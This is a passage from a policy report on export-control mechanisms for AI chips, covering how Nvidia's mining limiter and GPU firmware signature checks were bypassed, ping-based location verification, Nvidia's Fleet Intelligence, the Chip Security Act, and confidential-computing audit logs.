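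The revised limiter held at full strength for about three months. On August 15, 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that a mining program had raised the mining rate from 50 percent to 68–70 percent of normal. Lilly wrote in *You Can Partially Restore GeForce RTX 30 LHR Crypto Mining Hashrate* that the program apparently worked with most of Nvidia's current drivers, though he had not tested it. If so, the miners had probably found a weakness in how the driver recognized or slowed the workload, and did not need to break a signature. Another program used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

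In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and stole about a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) reports that the group offered to sell a bypass for the limiter. The group also demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter. When Nvidia refused, the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*.

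In May 2022, NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, released a complete bypass. Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti for *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* and saw the hash rate rise from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110 MH/s. NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to keep Nvidia from fixing the flaw, as Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* suggests. It is unclear what weakness the bypass exploited or whether the stolen source code helped. The bypass did not at first work on two newer cards with a third version of the limiter, but by May 19 NiceHash had recovered 90 percent of their speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

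Nvidia removed the limiter from its driver about a month after Ethereum stopped using GPU mining on September 15, 2022. PC Gamer mined a related currency on an RTX 3080 Ti at 75 MH/s with an older driver and 103 MH/s with the new one (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022). Nvidia's release notes did not mention the change (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*, 2022).

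A temporary obstacle may have been enough for Nvidia, because the full bypass arrived when cards were returning to normal prices and an RTX 3080 Ti earned only about $3.50 a day from mining. A restriction on AI chips, however, might have to last for the hardware's whole working life.

### The firmware reports of 2023

Since the GeForce 900 series, Nvidia's consumer GPUs have had a security processor on the chip that blocks unauthorized firmware. In August 2023, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) made the more serious claim that two hobbyist tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, could bypass the signature checks and put almost any firmware on almost any GeForce card. If owners could run their own firmware on a current GPU, they could also delete a license check from it.

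A card's firmware is checked twice. The installation tool checks the file before writing it to the card's memory, and the chip checks the firmware again at startup. A modified tool can skip its own check without affecting the chip's.

The evidence suggests that on recent cards only the installation tool's check failed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* reports that on the two newest generations, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, the tools supported only "cross-flashing", which means installing firmware that Nvidia has signed for a different card. An anonymous commenter on OSNews wrote that the chip still checked signatures at start-up, and quoted the developer of NVflashk as doubting that his tool could install modified firmware. The comment is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with HotHardware's report.

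In *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards*, Peddie made the stronger claim that the signature-check bypass also worked on the RTX 4090, an Ada card, but added that his firm had not examined the tools. The reports leave more doubt about older cards, because HotHardware implies that their owners could do more than cross-flash. None of these outlets reported a response from Nvidia, and it is unclear whether the company has since tightened either check.

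Cross-flashing, or installing another model's firmware, could still let an owner avoid a license check. According to the OSNews comment, all cards of one generation share a signing key. If related data-center GPUs do too, an owner might look for genuine firmware from a sister model without the check. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to tie each firmware file to a particular model or retire every version that lacks the check across the whole family. The 2021 developer driver exposed the same limitation, since a signature proves who issued the code but not that the code contains the restriction.

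### How far the comparison with a license goes

The limiter had a harder technical task than Petrie's license because it had to distinguish mining from games and scientific computing. Miners could alter their programs until the driver no longer recognized them as mining. Petrie's license only counts running time, so the owner gains nothing by disguising a workload. Several of the limiter's other problems would also affect the license.

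| What weakened the limiter | Would it weaken a usage license? |
|---|---|
| Mining software that avoided the slowdown | Mostly no, because the license does not depend on the type of work |
| A genuine driver without the full restriction | Yes, until the manufacturer bars that version on each GPU |
| Cards sold before the restriction | Yes, unless their owners install the update |
| Theft of source code | Yes, because the code helps attackers look for flaws |
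| NiceHash's undisclosed method | Unknown |
| Removal by the manufacturer | Yes, unless other parties must also approve new firmware |

Nvidia seems to have moved away from recognizing workloads in at least one later product. Before the release of the RTX 5090D, a card for China designed to meet American export rules, a forum user reported that it locked itself about three seconds into certain kinds of work. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* repeats this account, whose only source is that post. For the card's successor, Nvidia narrowed the memory bus and reduced the memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes, according to Jon Peddie Research's *second best not good enough says china*, and a driver change cannot restore the missing memory.

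The likely attackers also differ. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter could make about $5 a day. If halving the hash rate also halved those earnings, a bypass on 1,000 cards would be worth roughly $2,500 a day, or $900,000 a year. This was enough to attract commercial software companies, which could spread the cost of one bypass over all their users. A government trying to unlock AI chips could spend far more and would not need to make a profit. It could also recruit insiders and steal signing keys, whereas the miners relied on what they could learn from products on sale, apart from anything they bought from Lapsus$.

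Data-center GPUs start from a stronger position because attestation would let a regulator see which firmware an H100 is running. Published accounts of the limiter describe nothing similar, so Nvidia probably had no reliable way to tell which cards were running the developer driver. A license could also be built into the GPU's firmware instead of a driver on the host. These differences make the limiter a poor guide to how many months a license would last. It is better evidence that Nvidia can ship a restriction quickly when it wants to, though the limiter protected Nvidia's own gaming business, while a license would mainly serve a regulator.

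### Whether someone will always find the flaw

Some security experts expect any such mechanism to fail once enough depends on it. In an essay on the CNAS and RAND proposals, Chris Rohlf (2024) compares them to the digital locks that media companies put on films and music. He argues that a state would extract the firmware from the chip and search it for errors, and that disguising the code is not guaranteed to prevent this. The state would also try to steal the source code and hack the devices of the engineers who wrote it. Such protected environments often run code written in C, where memory-handling mistakes are common and can let an attacker take control. A flaw would be hard to fix because the attacker would have the chip.

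Rohlf concludes that the implementation must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. The 2022 theft from Nvidia supports part of his argument, since a criminal group obtained the kind of source code he expects states to look for. The limiter supports it less strongly, because Nvidia built it to protect graphics-card sales for a few seasons.

CNAS is more hopeful about the record, pointing out that on-chip mechanisms already keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, let Google confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and help to stop cheating in multiplayer games. The iPhone is the strongest example. Rohlf accepts that its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, has largely withstood attack in recent years. But he discounts the example because breaking into a phone matters much less than defeating an export control, so an adversary would invest far more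 in defeating the control.

The objection is fair, but it probably understates how much people want to break into iPhones. Police forces and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to, and even one unlocked phone can be valuable to them, whereas an owner hiding a large training run needs thousands of GPUs to work reliably together. The iPhone example therefore suggests that a company can resist attacks for years, at least if it designs the chip and its software together and keeps improving both.

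It is much weaker support for a firmware update, because the Secure Enclave is dedicated hardware. CNAS also warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the device. Rohlf judges a design by whether an attack on it can be scaled. A design could pass if the attacker had to extract a unique key from each chip with custom equipment, but a single memory error in the shared firmware could defeat a license installed by update.

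CNAS proposes testing the security features of today's AI chips by offering a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in them. Governments would then rely on the mechanisms first in settings where an attack is less likely, and only later in chips exported to China. The prize would test the hardware that a license would run on, rather than gaming cards or iPhones. It could not prove that an H100 is secure, since a state that found a flaw would keep it secret.

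## Location reporting on GPUs already in use

Location reporting could help a regulator find out which country a GPU is in, which a usage license does not reveal. The reporting does not stop a GPU from working, and much of it can run on hardware that owners already have.

In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that BIS has no reliable way to know where exported chips end up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers often use false shipping papers. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that American authorities arrested a man on October 1, 2026, on suspicion of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents listing Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

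### How a delay-based check works

A regulator can't rely on the location a GPU reports, because the owner controls the computer that relays it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore looks for methods that would work even if the owner had a strong motive to give a false location. It concludes that delay-based schemes, usually called "ping-based" checks in policy debate, appear the most promising. These schemes work in four steps.

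1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the GPU a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts a timer.
2. The GPU signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the GPU's certificate, which confirms that this particular GPU answered.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance, since no signal travels faster than light.

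If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the GPU can be at most v × t / 2 from the server. For example, if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, light could have covered about 3,000 km there and back, so the GPU is within 1,500 km. Light in glass fiber travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

The larger figure is the safe one to use against a dishonest owner. Radio links carry signals at almost the speed of light, so an owner who replaced part of the fiber route with radio could be more than 1,000 km away and still answer in time.

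For export controls, a rough location is often good enough. If the landmark server is in Singapore, a limit of 1,500 km rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away, and everything beyond it, but does not show whether the GPU is in Malaysia or a neighboring country. El Español describes a system with several such servers around the world, which would narrow the area to the overlap between their circles. It remains difficult to verify locations near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to rule out that a GPU had crossed the border.

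The calculation also treats signing as instantaneous. If the GPU spent 4 of the 10 milliseconds on the signature, the signal traveled for only 6, and the true limit would be 900 km. The server can subtract the 4 milliseconds only if the owner cannot make the GPU sign faster. Otherwise it has to count the whole delay, and every millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the possible distance. A GPU that signs slowly could then fail the test even if it were next to the server.

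### Why extra delay does not help a smuggler

A GPU's owner can delay its answer but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. People can mislead an ordinary website about their location by sending their traffic through a computer in another country. If the owner of a GPU in Shanghai did this through Malaysia, the challenge would still have to travel to Shanghai and back, and the detour would add to the delay. The owner couldn't prepare the answer in Malaysia either, because the random number is new each time and only the GPU can sign it.

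The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay enlarges the area where a chip might be, and that an area that is too large or includes an adversary's territory would look suspicious. But slow answers can also have innocent causes, such as network congestion or an indirect cable route. The server can filter out much of this delay by repeating the test and keeping the fastest result, since one fast answer is enough to limit how far away the chip can be.

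The location check works only if the signing key stays inside the GPU. If an owner extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could sign challenges for a GPU in Shanghai, and the server would receive a fast, valid answer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that location checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. This argument holds for laboratory attacks on single chips, but not for a firmware flaw that would let owners read out the keys with a program.

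A successful test also covers only the moment it took place. An owner could pass a test and ship the GPU to China the next day. The next challenge would then bring a late answer or none, which would alert the regulator without revealing where the GPU had gone. Honest owners also have GPUs that do not answer, because they are broken, in storage or on an isolated network. Somebody has to follow up on late and missing answers, and the regulator needs some penalty for owners who cannot explain them.

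### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a service called Fleet Intelligence that reports on installed GPUs, though it was designed mainly for maintenance. It tracks power use, temperature, workload and signs of failing parts. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and made it generally available in May 2026. It is free for owners of Nvidia's data-center GPUs.

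The data center's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator downloads the package, creates an enrollment token and runs a command that connects the agent to Nvidia's service. The server should appear in the operator's inventory one to five minutes after the agent starts. The agent only reads data and can't change how a GPU works. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects.

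Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It also offers attestation on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to Nvidia, the agent obtains signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it.

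Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but does not run this check on them. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the service attests only GPUs outside confidential-computing mode. The H100 does have a signing key and can sign attestation reports in confidential-computing mode, so another program might be able to use that ability. For the many Hopper GPUs already in data centers, Fleet Intelligence's inventory currently relies on the operator's own software.

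### Where the location comes from

According to the user guide, operators enter the location of their servers. They create "compute zones", which can stand for data centers, states or countries, and assign their servers to these zones. A new server starts as "unassigned". The guide does not describe any measurement of delay.

Press reports suggest that Nvidia can do more than this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* mentions an earlier report that the company had developed software to estimate GPUs' locations from their telemetry and network delays. Nvidia may already make such estimates on its own servers, or may do so for audits in the future. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not explained exactly how audits will verify location.

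A signature alone doesn't show how far away a GPU is. A Blackwell GPU in Shanghai could produce a genuine attestation report, and its owner could forward it through a server in Malaysia. If nobody times the response, the detour goes unnoticed. To turn attestation into a location check, Nvidia or a regulator would have to add landmark servers and a timed challenge. Until then, an operator who moves a server without updating its compute zone may well go undetected.

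### Who receives the data

Published accounts disagree about how much Nvidia can see. According to Nvidia's documents, the agent sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where customers view it through an online portal. Jacobs concludes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia could notice chips in countries where they are not allowed. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

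The most plausible explanation is that the data sits on Nvidia's servers but in the customer's account, and that the company does not routinely search it for smuggled chips. Nvidia says it will gather anonymous fault data from all users, so it has some access.

Operators can download their inventory as a spreadsheet, which they could edit before giving it to an auditor. An auditor who viewed the inventory directly in Nvidia's service would at least know that nobody had changed it after it arrived there. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, so a yearly audit could cover most of the time since the last one, but operators can set a different period.

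### What happens to a GPU that nobody enrolls

If an owner never installs the agent, the GPU still works normally, and Fleet Intelligence receives no sign that the GPU exists. Jacobs concludes that the service is unlikely to meaningfully control smuggling as long as participation is voluntary. TechCrunch similarly reports that the tool cannot identify smuggled GPUs by itself.

An auditor could still detect missing GPUs by comparing enrollments with sales records. If a company bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 9,200, the auditor could ask about the other 800. Some might be spares or awaiting repair, and an inspector could ask to see them. Manufacturers keep the records needed for this comparison. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that after Blackwell servers reportedly turned up in Shanghai, Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, identified them as units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late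 2025. Those records helped only after someone had found the servers, but a requirement to enroll every GPU would let an auditor notice a gap much earlier.

### Which parts are software and which are firmware

Operators enroll GPUs by installing software, so Fleet Intelligence is mostly a software system. It relies on firmware for the signed measurements, and a delay-based check would also rely on firmware for the signed answer to each challenge.

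| Part | Where it runs | What protects it from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, temperature and workload data | Software on the owner's server | Very little, because the owner administers the server |
| Compute zone | Nvidia's portal, where the operator enters it | Nothing, unless someone checks it independently |
| Signed measurements (Blackwell and later) | GPU firmware, with a key in the chip | Secure boot and the secrecy of the key |
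| Comparison with reference values | Nvidia's servers | The owner does not control them |
| Timed challenge, if someone adds one | Landmark server and GPU | The speed of light and the secrecy of the key |

The agent in the first row is open source, so customers can confirm that it does not spy on them, but a dishonest operator can also write a modified version that sends invented data. The signature on the measurements does not cover the temperature readings or the number of hours a GPU has worked. An auditor should therefore treat the signed identity and firmware measurements as evidence and the rest as the operator's own report.

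A delay-based check might need no new firmware on GPUs that can already sign a fresh challenge, which is a large advantage over the usage license. A manufacturer might still want to update the firmware to make signing faster or more predictable, since time spent signing increases the maximum distance calculated from the delay.

### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that refused to join.

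A broader requirement followed on November 30, the day before Nvidia's chief executive answered questions in Congress. It applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products remain where they are allowed to be.

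Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News. That is a large number for a tool that became generally available only that spring, which suggests that installing the software is not a serious obstacle. But it is less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. It is also unclear from the total how many of the GPUs are Hoppers, which the service cannot attest, or how many are in countries where smuggling is common.

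The requirement leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities, even though C4ADS found that restricted chips reach China through university purchases. A shell company that plans to resell its servers also has no reason to describe itself as a neocloud. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Nvidia's main way to enforce the requirement is probably to withhold future supply, which would do little to deter a buyer who planned to disappear after one large order.

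### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would replace such company policies with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025. The bill's central term is "chip security mechanism". TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which calls for mechanisms "that implement location verification, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. The text does not prescribe a particular technology.

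The range of acceptable mechanisms is wide. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals. A company attestation here is a statement by the company and need not include a signature from the GPU. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also mentions export certificates and software that authenticates the chip. According to Eastland, the version headed for the defense bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or an "inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, would fit the words "inventory monitoring" better than a strict definition of location verification. Which mechanisms qualify will therefore depend largely on the rules the department writes.

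The bill also limits what the government could demand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for the bill, and its *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area.

As introduced, the act gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, exporters would also have to tell BIS if someone had diverted or tampered with their products, and the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms within a year. The departments would then review the available technology annually for three years and decide whether to require any of it.

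The act's original text requires a chip to have the mechanism "before it is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" to or in a foreign country. This does not seem to cover a GPU that is already in Malaysia and stays with its owner, but it would apply if the owner sold the GPU to another Malaysian company or sent it abroad. A smuggler would ignore the duty in either case. The act would therefore mostly create a record of chips sold after it takes effect, and older chips would be added only gradually, through resale.

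The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that senators then included a companion version in their annual defense authorization bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed to join the final defense package. Eastland's sources said that the three chip bills in the package had changed little, but congressional leaders had not yet released the text, so the definition and deadlines could still differ from those of 2025. If the 180-day deadline remains and the president signs the package by the end of December, the Commerce Department would have until late June 2027.

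### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster remembers Nvidia's representatives reacting in private talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". On its own, this unconfirmed account would be weak evidence.

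Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that delay-based verification already has commercial uses and that researchers have demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia itself later called Fleet Intelligence a tool for verifying location and required foreign customers to use it. It is also hard to call the bill as a whole "infeasible", because companies could comply through inspections of their customers' facilities.

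The criticism that location checks are untested is fairer, at least for ping-based checks on a large scale. A demonstration on a few H100s does not show how often GPUs with honest owners would fail because of slow networks, how many landmark servers a country would need, or whether a state could extract the keys. Data centers without an internet connection could not answer the challenges at all, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits as the alternative for them. Nvidia can probably build a location check, but nobody has yet shown how well one works against thousands of uncooperative owners.

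In a 2026 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the costs and benefits of different location checks. They identified ping-based checks and physical inspections as the two best methods, and found ping-based checks more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

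This ranking makes sense because, once the landmark servers are running, another challenge costs almost nothing, whereas every inspection requires someone to travel to the site. Inspections are still necessary because they can catch what the timer misses. Suppose a data center has registered 10,000 GPUs, but 500 of them are in China and the owner answers their challenges with extracted keys. An inspector who asks to see 60 randomly chosen GPUs from the register has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of choosing at least one that is missing. The inspector would also have to tell a working GPU from a decoy.

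### China's questions about backdoors

American plans to track chips have also caused concern in China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU it had designed for Chinese customers under American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to access a device. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature.

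Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The company repeated the denial when it announced Fleet Intelligence, adding that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology.

A location check doesn't contradict this denial. The GPU needs no positioning hardware, because the server calculates the distance from how long the answer takes. The key that signs the answer already exists for other purposes, and the server doesn't need to be able to change or stop the GPU. The Heritage Foundation adds that a delay-based check can confirm a location without sending any other data about the customer.

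A Chinese buyer still has little reason to trust Nvidia's assurances. The buyer can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, but not that of the GPU's firmware. American law could also require more of Nvidia in the future. Foster's planned licensing bill would make the company add something close to the kill switch that it has said its chips should not have, even if it announced the function openly. Independent experts could reduce the distrust by examining the firmware and confirming that each GPU runs the version they examined. Attestation can confirm the version, but only Nvidia can give the experts the firmware's source code.

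## Signed records of AI workloads from confidential computing

Location checks and tools such as Fleet Intelligence can help a regulator find a GPU, but most rules about AI concern what the GPU computes. Confidential computing can provide evidence of those computations on many GPUs already in use, without any change to the chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that third parties can write the necessary software.

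Nvidia developed the feature for customers who want to keep their models and data secret from the company running the data center. That company normally controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, and can use it to read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the server's main processor (CPU) encrypts the memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. The GPU's driver runs inside this virtual machine. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, an H100 can use the feature only in a server whose CPU has Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology.

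Unlike these customers, who worry about the data center's operator, a regulator worries about the developer who writes and runs the AI code. A large developer may also own the data center, in which case it controls the machines as well as the software.

### From hardware keys to an auditor's log

EQTY Lab, which makes tools for recording AI workloads, uses a chain of signatures that begins with keys in the hardware. Petrie and Aarne outline the chain, and Nvidia's documents provide some of the details.

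1. The CPU and the GPU each hold a private signing key in protected hardware.
2. At start-up, the CPU signs measurements of the software in the confidential virtual machine, and the GPU signs its usual attestation report.
3. A verifier checks both. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's Remote Attestation Service can check them together. The GPU runs programs only after attestation succeeds.
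4. The record signed with the hardware keys also covers a new session key, which ties that key to this particular environment.
5. When the developer later loads training code or data, software in the virtual machine signs a record of it with the session key and adds the record to a log.
6. An auditor receives the log together with the code and data, checks that they match, and follows the signatures back to the hardware keys.

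If a developer claims to have trained a model on one dataset but loaded another, the hashes will not match. The developer can't alter the log afterwards, because the session key needed to sign the new entry is inside the protected virtual machine.

Relying on these signed records assumes that the software loaded at the start keeps the session key secret and records everything it should. Attestation identifies that software but does not show that it is free of errors or backdoors. The auditor therefore has to inspect both the logging program and the operating system around it before relying on the logs.

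### EQTY Lab and Mithril Security

EQTY Lab introduced its system, Verifiable Compute, with Intel and Nvidia on December 18, 2024. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that EQTY Lab has joined, describes "hardware-based cryptographic notaries" that record every data object and piece of code in an AI workload. According to Hedera (2024), a partner in the launch, the system also anchors its records on Hedera's public network. If a developer publishes the hash of a log there, the hash lets an auditor detect whether the log was later replaced, but not whether the original entries were true.

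EQTY Lab has since moved to newer GPUs and a different kind of customer. In July 2025, it reported being among the first organizations to develop on Blackwell's confidential-computing features. In March 2026, it presented Verifiable Runtime, which combines confidential GPUs with Nvidia's BlueField data processors to control and record what AI agents do inside a business. An agent cannot use its own tools to change the security policies. This suggests that commercial demand comes more from companies that want to supervise their own software than from developers that want to prove to a government how they trained a model.

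Mithril Security, a startup that works on AI privacy, took a similar approach to training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a proof of concept that Mithril developed with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that many computers already have, to check the state of the system and then certify hashes of a training run's inputs and outputs. Mithril's *AICert v1.0* describes a version that covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and gives the full training process as a later aim.

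Mithril Security acknowledges that AICert proves only where a model came from. Someone still has to inspect the developer's code and data, as well as AICert itself. The company's website still listed AICert in mid-2026, though this is weak evidence that development continues.

### Checking a log without seeing the model

In the simplest version, the auditor sees all the code and data. A developer is unlikely to accept this if the auditor works for a rival government, so Petrie and Aarne suggest automating the check inside the protected environment. The developer could write its models through an interface that blocks forbidden workloads, or a program could infer the type of workload from the code and usage data. A developer could also make a narrow claim, such as an upper limit on a model's size, and have the software verify only that claim. If the workload passes, the session key signs a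 certificate that reveals nothing else about it.

*PAL\*M* (2026) presents a system that attests to properties of training and inference (the use of a trained model), implemented with Intel TDX and an H100. Training datasets are large, so programs usually read them in pieces, often in a new random order on each pass. An ordinary hash changes with the order. *PAL\*M* proposes a multiset hash, which depends only on which records the program has read and how often. A simplified version would hash each record separately and add the results, so that h(a) + h(b) + h(c) gives the same total in any order. The hash is also incremental, so the software can update it as it reads more records instead of rehashing the whole dataset.

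Counting FLOP automatically from the GPU itself would be harder. Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode, because an intruder could use them to infer what a customer is doing. Verification software would instead have to calculate the total from the recorded code and the size of the data. A separate development mode leaves the counters on, and according to ACM Queue, the attestation report shows when a GPU is in that mode.

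### GPUs and servers that Nvidia supports in 2026

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's confidential computing as an early-access release for single servers with Intel or AMD CPUs. It did not yet support training across several servers or Nvidia's own Grace CPUs. The version history of Nvidia's white paper lists a "General Access Release" in February 2024, so "early access" may have been out of date for some configurations. Support is much wider at the end of 2026.

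| Hardware | GPUs in one protected environment | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | 1 | None |
| Eight-GPU Hopper servers, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| HGX B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the protected domain |

The Hopper rows matter most for GPUs already in data centers. For Protected PCIe, NVIDIA requires firmware version 1.7.0 or later and a recent driver, so some owners would have to install an ordinary update first. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers, states that every GPU in a server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. A mixed server is "not supported", which means that NVIDIA doesn't maintain that configuration. The hardware may still allow it, so an auditor shouldn't assume that mixing is impossible.

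NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also describes Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model's owner controls a dedicated machine without a separate hypervisor operator. Super Protocol (2026), which sells confidential-computing services, reports that NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal for existing Grace Blackwell systems on October 21, 2026. If so, it closes part of the gap that Petrie and Aarne identified. But the customer has to build and secure the whole software stack, including the host's operating system, which would give an auditor much more code to inspect.

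Even the largest of these environments is small compared with a frontier training run. A run on 16,000 H100s would use 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and the developer would have to produce 2,000 attested logs and show how they relate to one another. With 72-GPU racks, the developer would need 223 logs. The logs would also need to cover data that moves between servers, because otherwise a developer could bring in results from unlogged machines.

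The slowdown from confidential computing is less of an obstacle. Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, and in its inference tests of a large language model on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the workload. Training might behave differently. Corvex (2026), an AI cloud company, claims to have confidential computing in production on B200 servers, so some operators already find the slowdown acceptable for commercial reasons.

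### Workloads outside the record

A signed log covers only the sessions that the owner chose to record. The owner can turn off the H100's confidential mode with an administrative tool and a GPU reset. The GPU then works normally and produces no log. The owner could therefore keep a complete and accurate record of a permitted training run, then do a forbidden run on the same GPUs the next day without recording it.

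An auditor could use compute accounting to look for unlogged GPU time. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days, and its logs cover 90 percent of those hours. The other 720,000 GPU-hours could supply about 10^24 FLOP at the training speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed earlier. That is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, so ten such months would reach it. The company might truthfully explain that the GPUs were idle or under repair, but the auditor couldn't confirm this from the logs.

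Requiring owners to keep every declared GPU in a recorded session, even when it is idle, could reduce the uncertainty. A GPU must reset before leaving confidential mode, and Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a reset destroys the temporary keys that protect its memory. Leaving the mode should therefore interrupt the session, and an auditor who sent fresh challenges at random times could notice the interruption. Maintenance would also interrupt sessions, so the owner would have to explain many harmless interruptions. The requirement would not cover GPUs that the auditor doesn't know exist, though rule-checking firmware on the GPU itself might narrow that gap.

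Confidential computing allows a limited kind of enforcement when a customer runs a model that someone else owns. In the design NVIDIA presents in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a key service releases the keys to an encrypted model only after the environment passes an integrity check. The model's owner could use this to ensure that a customer runs the model only with approved software. It would not restrain a developer that already holds its own model unencrypted, or one that trains a new model from scratch.

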